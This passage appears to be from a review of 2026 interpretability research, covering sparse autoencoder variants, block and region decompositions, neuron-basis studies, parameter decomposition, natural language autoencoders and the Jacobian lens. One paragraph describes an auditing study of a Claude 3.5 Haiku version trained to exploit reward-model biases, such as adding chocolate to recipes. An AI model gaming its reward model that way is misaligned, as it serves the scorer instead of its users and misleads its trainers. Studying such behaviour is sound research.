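Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both limits in tests on artificial clusters. ReLU and threshold autoencoders had latents that identified an easily separated cluster with a perfect F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1, but no latent scored above 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. In another test, on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, the fixed-k autoencoder explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

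Their own design, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype point wᵢ and computes

f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into non-negative values that add up to 1, many of them zero. SpaDE did well on both tests, but the tests suited it because every data point belonged to exactly one cluster. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. A token in real text usually has many features at once, and values that must add up to 1 are an awkward way to represent them. The other encoders' failures still show that a concept can be missing from a catalogue simply because the encoder's design doesn't suit it.

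### Levels and trees

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains small dictionaries inside larger ones. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses one for Gemma 2 2B with about 32,000 latents in five sets. The first set has to approximate the activation vector alone, and each later set reduces the error that the earlier ones leave. If x̂ₗ is the contribution of set l, the loss is

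‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₁ − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₁ − x̂₂ − x̂₃‖² + …

Early latents therefore become general and later ones specific. The loss also discourages absorption. If a "dog" latent in the first set stopped firing on labradors, the first term of the loss would rise, because a "labrador" latent in a later set cannot help with that term's reconstruction.

The levels don't show which specific latent belongs under which general one. Researchers often decide this by activation coverage, counting latent c as a child of latent p if p is active on nearly all the tokens that activate c. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that this test can produce false matches. One latent with no clear meaning fired on 20 per cent of tokens and so counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another fired on words such as "today" and "morning", but also very weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat",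 so a latent for political parties counted as its child.

They add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

It is high only if both decoder directions help rebuild the child's concept. The political latent fails because the direction for times of day contributes almost nothing to it.

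Their Tree SAE assigns each latent at most one parent, from an earlier level, and sets the child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The loss is the nested one above, plus a term that revives dead latents. Training also moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error. Cao and colleagues report many more coherent pairs than in other designs, with similar or better results on absorption and reconstruction.

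The coherent pairs are weak evidence of a tree inside the model, because training promotes both properties that define a good pair. Coverage is perfect by construction, and Cao and colleagues prove that the loss pushes the parent's direction towards the child's concept. A tree also allows only one parent per latent, so a latent for Einstein could go under "physicist" or "German", but not both.

The nested loss also fixes an angle that ordinary training leaves open. Peng and colleagues showed that a parent with direction a and a child with direction b can equally well have the directions a and b − λa. In a nested dictionary, the error after the parent's level includes the length of b − λa, which is smallest when

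λ = (a · b)/‖a‖²

The child's direction is then perpendicular to the parent's. If a and b overlap positively and the parent's direction stays fixed, the loss therefore favours a perpendicular offset whatever the model does, so finding one in such a dictionary would not support Park and colleagues' result on concept hierarchies.

Matching pursuit reaches a similar arrangement through the encoder. It finds the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the one-step encoder gave the vector 2d₁ + d₂ the code (1.5, 0, 0) and missed feature 2. Matching pursuit also starts with 1.5 for latent 1, but the remainder is (0, 0.87), which gives latent 2 a value of 0.75. With further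 rounds, the code converges to the correct (2, 1, 0). Encoding is slower because each step depends on the one before. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) also warn in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the subtraction encourages a new way of merging features.

### Blocks of directions

Trees still give every latent a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the direction with a block, a small set of directions that switch on and off together. The reconstruction has the same form as the sum that Engels and colleagues used for features with several dimensions:

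x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

Here Dᵢ contains the b directions of block i, and zᵢ contains the b coordinates along them. The encoder computes every zᵢ, keeps the k with the largest norm ‖zᵢ‖ and sets the others to zero. With b = 1, this is close to an ordinary fixed-k autoencoder.

The coordinates can be negative, because a ReLU would restrict each block to a wedge of its subspace. Individual coordinates have no meaning, since rotating the axes inside a block changes them but not the reconstruction. Researchers therefore use the length of a block's coordinate vector to measure how strongly the concept is present, and the principal components of the block's contributions to find where in the concept's range the activation lies.

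Fel and colleagues derive the design from a prior, as Lubana and colleagues did for ordinary autoencoders. Suppose each block is off with probability 1 − π and otherwise lies anywhere in a ball of volume V with equal probability. If the noise has variance σ², finding the most probable code means minimising

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π)

The penalty for activating a block doesn't depend on the position inside it. This removes the incentive to tile a simple circle, since one block covers the plane and a second block there wouldn't reduce the penalty.

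The paper tests three versions. The first learns the encoder and decoder separately, the second uses perpendicular directions within each block and the decoder's transpose as the encoder, and the third replaces the fixed k with a penalty on the blocks' lengths. On artificial data with 128 features, half of them line segments and half curved shapes, the best single block explained between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of a feature's contribution. An ordinary autoencoder explained about 53 per cent, even when it could use as many latents as the feature had dimensions. But the data were generated from the same formula the method assumes, so this mainly shows that training works when the assumptions are true.

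Jerpelea and Ananthram, who had no part in developing the method, repeated this kind of test with ten random seeds. On average, one block explained 77 per cent of a feature's contribution, compared with 36 per cent for a single latent and 65 per cent for latents grouped after training. When features tended to occur together, a block still explained 77 per cent, while the best method of grouping latents after training fell to 59 per cent.

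Some shapes still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. When eight blocks were active instead of the correct four, every feature split. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete, so that only the stronger could be active on a given input. This raised the share of shapes recovered well from 77 to 90 per cent. In real vision models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks.

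### How many dimensions a visual concept has

Fel and colleagues then trained the method on DINOv3, a model that turns images into activation vectors without labels. Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so they compared block sizes by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a set accuracy:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + bits for the coordinates + bits for the error + a share of the dictionary

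C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks out of G. Naming 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, those 16 blocks contain 48 of the 24,576 directions, and naming the 48 individually takes about 497 bits.

Descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block in the version with perpendicular directions, and with one to three in the version with a separate encoder. Fel and colleagues say that the general advantage of blocks is more reliable than any particular size. The comparison keeps the numbers of blocks and active blocks fixed as the blocks widen, so the ordinary autoencoder has fewer directions in total and fewer active values.

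They also used stable rank to measure how many of its dimensions each block used. Stable rank is usually the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so a block with variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a summary for a wider audience, that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions.

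That number depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. Effective rank gives them more, and by that measure the 16-dimensional blocks used about ten dimensions in two of the three versions and fewer than three in the other. Blocks can also merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three line segments in one three-dimensional block, and a block that merged three equally strong, unrelated lines would have a stable rank of 3, the typical value in DINOv3. Unlimited merging would probably have pushed the stable rank higher as the blocks grew, so the levelling off suggests some limit, but it doesn't establish that the typical block holds one concept with three dimensions.

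Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions so that each feature could use a block of the right size, but every selection rule they tested failed. The correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but training did not find it because features settled early in blocks of the wrong size.

Individual blocks provide better evidence. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at one orientation, and later found sparse autoencoder latents that respond to the orientations in between. A single block stayed active at every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, components that repeated once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance in the block's contribution. The component that repeats twice explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and the same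 curve upside down.

In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for blocks that track lighting. They rendered twelve three-dimensional objects under a moving simulated sun and ranked the blocks by how closely they followed the sun's position. The length of one block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, and another block followed the amount of shadow, whatever the object. This evidence is more convincing than a label written after looking at examples, because the renderer set the lighting independently of the dictionary.

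### Groups in language models

Fel and colleagues do not extend their count to language. They suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly, partly because activations in a text depend on earlier tokens. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports blocks related to language, vision and movement, but in models that control robots.

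The most direct evidence comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who trained a similar design on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. A penalty on each group's combined encoder and decoder matrix is meant to remove dimensions the group does not need. The table compares this version with ordinary designs with the same number of directions. The absorption figures are averages over ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

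| Design | Fidelity | Absorption | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed k | 99.6% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Fixed average k | 99.7% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Nested (Matryoshka) | 99.6% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| Groups of six | 98.7% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

The groups roughly halve absorption, but the remaining loss in fidelity is more than three times that of the other designs, and labels describe the groups less well. In another test, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group that best detected a family and used its six coordinates to predict the member, such as which weekday a text mentioned. The predictions were correct 86 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the set of up to six ordinary latents that best detected the family. The test somewhat favours groups, because the latents that best detect a family need not be the ones that distinguish its members.

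In Mistral, one group contained the months in a ring, in calendar order. Adding a vector from this group raised the probability that the model would name a month next from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent, while random vectors and vectors from other groups never raised it above 8.3 per cent. On prompts that called for a month, removing the group's subspace lowered the probability from 86 to 41 per cent. In GPT-2, a single group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. This could be one concept of calendar time or several concepts sharing a group. These examples show that some concepts in language models fit groups well, but not that most do.

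### Regions instead of sums

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from a different assumption. Their method divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre μ and ten directions of variation W. An activation in a region is approximately

x ≈ μ + Wz

When several regions fit, the method averages over them, weighting each by its probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, most regions covered a theme, such as film genres, while in Gemma 2 2B they more often covered a single word in different contexts. This method, too, splits broad concepts such as emotions across several neighbouring regions.

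By median score, moving activations towards a region's centre steered Gemma about twice as well as adding a sparse autoencoder direction. It steered Llama about a third better, except at one layer, where the advantage disappeared. Prompting worked better than either method. Shafran and colleagues also found that interpretable parts made up 96 per cent of their decomposition, measured by length, compared with 29 per cent for sparse autoencoders. However, their decomposition has only two parts, and describing a text's general theme is easier than explaining dozens of separate contributions.

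Fel and colleagues object that this method treats features as alternatives. If "red" and "square" have separate regions, equal weights mean that the activation belongs to one or the other, and the reconstruction is halfway between the two centres, whereas a red square needs their sum. The method could give red squares their own region, but it would then need one for every combination of features. On the artificial data with four features at a time, a single region explained only 38 per cent of a feature's contribution. This rose to 88 per cent when Fel and colleagues kept the learned directions but added the regions' contributions together, so the method had found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way.

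### Discovered or imposed

Blocks and regions both give good reconstruction and readable examples on real models, although they assume incompatible accounts of how an activation is composed. These results therefore can't show which account is right. A control has to allow the method to return a structure other than the one built into it.

One option is to train on data without that structure. For blocks, a researcher could replace the activations with random vectors that have the same variances and correlations, or with sums of single directions that occur as often as real features do. If the blocks still seem to have three dimensions, the method is producing that result. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Jerpelea and Ananthram report such a run for the dimension count. Fel and colleagues did use a matched control for the curves in InceptionV1. They passed an artificial signal that repeated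 only once per turn, plus noise, through the same trained block. The components that repeat two and three times each made up only 0.04 per cent of the variance, so the block had not created the ones found for the curves.

Dalili and Mahdavi came closest to the missing control with artificial data that mixed features of known dimension. Groups matched to eight-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.9, close to the correct value of 8. Groups matched to one-dimensional features should have had a rank of 1, but they had 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it. The method can tell the two kinds apart, but it makes single directions look like features with several dimensions. Fel and colleagues' DINOv3 results could have the same bias, but its size may differ because they used a different design and measure.

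Testing a method on data with known structure is most informative when that structure doesn't match what the method assumes. For example, Hindupur and colleagues tested ordinary encoders on clusters, and Jerpelea and Ananthram tested three-dimensional blocks on line segments. The same kind of test for a tree would use features that occur independently, so any parent and child pair it found would be false. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) needs such a check even more, because it uses labelled objects to guide the groups during training. Its groups responded to specific kinds of object more coherently than those of three comparable methods, but the guidance makes that result more likely.

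Agreement between methods also helps if they don't share the assumption in question. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks from different seeds mostly matched, but all the runs used three-dimensional blocks, so they could share the same error. The ring of months has broader support. Engels and colleagues found it by clustering ordinary latents, Karkada and colleagues predicted it from word counts, and Dalili and Mahdavi found it inside a group.

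*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), the Goodfire study that grouped latents by joint firing, offers a starting point for less familiar concepts. Its latents came from an ordinary dictionary without built-in blocks. Training a block-sparse dictionary on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B would show whether the same groups appear, and training another on matched random vectors would show how many groups appear by chance.

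## Descriptions that start from neurons, weights or sentences instead

Blocks and trees give a dictionary more structure, but researchers still have to train the dictionary before they can use it to study the model. In 2026 several teams tried to work without a dictionary. Some went back to the model's own neurons, some decomposed its weights, and some translated its activations into words.

### The case against tangled neurons

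Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons looked unreadable. In early work on image models, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron because there are too few neurons for each to have its own. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong. He blames architectural problems that overloaded InceptionV1's later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were.

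Cammarata, who worked on the original studies, retrained the model with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He rates 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks had broader subjects, rather than being the most arbitrary, as they should have been if a lack of room forced unrelated things together. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. This looks like feature splitting, except that it happens in the model itself rather than in an autoencoder trained on it.

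He mostly explains the remaining cases where several things share a neuron by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's response spreads during training from one thing to related things. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" extended to "diy" and then to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never side by side. This is a claim about organisation because it explains why particular things share a neuron, and researchers can check it by following neurons through training.

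The figures for language models are rougher. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Better tools account for part of the change. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until someone noticed that it often fired just before the word "boat", which a tool that analysed only earlier words had missed. But, as Cammarata acknowledges, the percentage also depends on what counts as one job, and a strict judge might give the "do it yourself" neuron two. The experiment on network size seems to me stronger evidence, though it concerns images.

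### How few neurons a model needs

An MLP's output has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. Both come from the model, so there is no reconstruction error. The difficulty is that far more neurons than latents are active at once.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether most of that activity matters. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent, or 0.058 if the normal loss were 2. In a study by He and colleagues, replacing the activations of a single layer of Llama with an autoencoder's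 output raised the loss by 0.162. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because the remaining ones keep their exact values.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The analysis includes random directions as a baseline. This baseline is necessary because an arbitrary mixture of neurons might also have a few describable roles.

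Research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy because random text seldom contains what a given neuron responds to, such as a mention of Colorado. A harder test removed the neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. On text where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Replacing every neuron at once would be harder still, because the errors could build up.

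The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and by smaller factors in two other families. Larger models therefore take longer to describe neuron by neuron, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active latents per token, but replacing neurons with transcoders generally distorts a model's predictions much more.

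The measurement also left out an MLP that Qwen3.6 applies to every token. With that MLP included, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12 per cent when they are all ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the router that assigns tokens to experts gave them only similar tokens.

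testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on, and whether they hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The last of these is a good test. In the experiments by Matsutani and colleagues, information about a word's place on a grid moved to different directions when the prompt contained demonstrations. A neuron's output vector can't move, so different neurons would have to supply the information, or the same ones in different proportions.

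### What a neuron adds

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still have a single effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

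Neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without any training steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons chosen this way detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

None of this removes superposition from the residual stream, where most sparse autoencoders work. A four-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer has 12,288 output vectors. If its residual stream has 768 dimensions, those vectors must overlap, however clean each neuron is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) makes the same point about any set of features, however good, and links it to the unused connections that Ameisen and colleagues found between transcoder latents. Turner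 and colleagues also say that neurons are polysemantic, meaning each contributes to several features, though they wrote two months before Cammarata.

The order of a list of neurons is as arbitrary as that of a feature catalogue, but neurons have the advantage that the connections between them are the model's own. A list of neurons shows little about geometry. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons central to addition in Llama, but still needed circular representations to explain what those neurons do.

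### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a model's weights that each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder Δ, which training keeps small:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Given an input x, piece c contributes (v_c · x) u_c. It reads x along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

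A separate network estimates how important each piece is for the current token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by some number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A piece with g = 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount, even to zero. Further penalties keep g low and discourage pieces that are important for many inputs.

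The predictions have to hold under every permitted combination of changes. Suppose one piece adds 1 to the score of a word and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unused pieces together would not show that these two matter. Removing only one changes the score, so both count as important. Since it is impossible to try every combination, training uses some chosen at random and others found by searching for those that cause the largest errors.

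Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this requirement should also prevent feature splitting. If labradors and poodles had separate pieces that read overlapping directions, a labrador would activate both, because a piece has no threshold. Removing the poodle piece would then change the output. Both pieces would count as important for every dog, so the split would offer no advantage.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces were used, and each token needed 205 on average. The table shows how well the model predicts text with only some of its weights. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model.

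| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

For GPT-4, replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's output left the equivalent of 10 per cent, so keeping 8 to 12 per cent while cutting down every layer is respectable. The two models differ so much in size that I wouldn't rely on the comparison. The decomposition also fails under a determined search for harmful combinations, with the divergence from the original predictions reaching 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but a gap that large means the importances are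 only approximate.

The method lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each used its standard training objective. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

Its clearest advantage is in attention. A head compares a query computed from one token with a key computed from another. If the query and key matrices are both sums of pieces, then the score, leaving out the encoding of position, is

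Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ · x_q)(uᵢ · uⱼ)(vⱼ · x_k)

Here i runs over the query pieces, j runs over the key pieces, and x_q and x_k are the two tokens' activation vectors. The middle factor is a fixed number for each pair, so the decomposition itself gives the relation between the two pieces. For example, a query piece that responds to some forms of verbs like "is" combines with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. The pieces usually span several heads, which suggests that single heads are the wrong unit.

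The method still has trouble determining what counts as a single unit. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the reading direction or against it, much like the two poles of a neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues also devised a way to cluster pieces into larger components but rarely used it. Parameter decomposition mainly addresses how parts act on one another, which is only one of the questions about organisation. It doesn't explain why the months lie on a circle, though it could show which weights use that circle.

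A forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. So far, the evidence comes from a model several hundred times smaller than the one Tigges and colleagues studied.

Weight-sparse transformers avoid the decomposition because training holds most of their weights at zero. Each neuron has few inputs and outputs, so a researcher can trace them. Sparsity also leaves less room for the spurious connections that Turner and colleagues describe and hope to identify and remove from ordinary models. However, circuits found in a sparse model explain an existing dense model only if the dense model computes in the same way, which needs separate evidence.

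### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of active latents with a few paragraphs of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version in which one copy of the language model receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a description. A second copy, cut off at the layer the vector came from, is trained to reconstruct the vector from that description. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the preceding text, after which the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow better reconstruction, which raises the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent. Most of the paper's case studies use Claude Opus 4.6, and one comes from an audit of Claude Mythos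 Preview.

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. But many details are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred on several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

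Editing a description can change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this redirected the rhyme about half the time.

Text can express relations that a list of latents leaves out. In one test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. A sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the bias. Text descriptions of the model's activations identified the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias, and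 agents that could read them found the cause even without access to the training data. The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because the model that wrote them began as a copy of the model under investigation and had already learned from the documents about those biases. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

The geometry is harder to get from text than from an ordinary feature dictionary, which has a decoder matrix whose angles a researcher can measure. Here the decoder is most of a language model. If a description mentions Monday, the second copy can place Monday correctly on the circle of weekdays because it has the circle in its own weights, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the words convey the arrangement.

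The descriptions are also unreliable as explanations of how one thing led to another. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus 4.6 ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph and found that a latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The evidence for the mechanism therefore came from latents and the connections between them, rather than from the descriptions.

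### Directions the model can put into words

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) starts from the vocabulary. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, on the same token and on later ones. Averaged over a thousand prompts, these effects form a matrix J. If U is the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each token, the lens reads an activation h as

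softmax(U · norm(J h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each row of U J is a direction with a word attached, so the labels come before the directions, unlike in a feature catalogue, where researchers find the directions first and then label them. Because there are more words than dimensions, an activation can be decomposed into these directions in many ways. The paper therefore considers only sums of a few directions with non-negative weights, and calls the set of these sums the J-space. Researchers still have to assume sparsity, as they do with a sparse autoencoder.

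The paper reports that with the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but did worse at more complex reasoning. The J-space directions also connect more broadly than other directions with the weights of earlier and later layers. The paper likens them to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use.

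A training experiment supports this. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model also behaved better when it wasn't interrupted, and removing the new word directions largely reversed the improvement.

No catalogue had supplied this finding about organisation, since it separates representations by their role in the computation rather than by topic or angle. It covers only part of what the model represents. Most features lie outside the J-space, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic method works only for concepts that fit in a single token. A ranked list with "Monday" at the top also doesn't show where Monday lies in relation to Thursday, although researchers could measure the angles between the directions behind the list. Park and colleagues could test their prediction about concept hierarchies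 only at the last layer, where the model compares activations with its word vectors. The rows of U J would provide approximate word vectors for earlier layers too.
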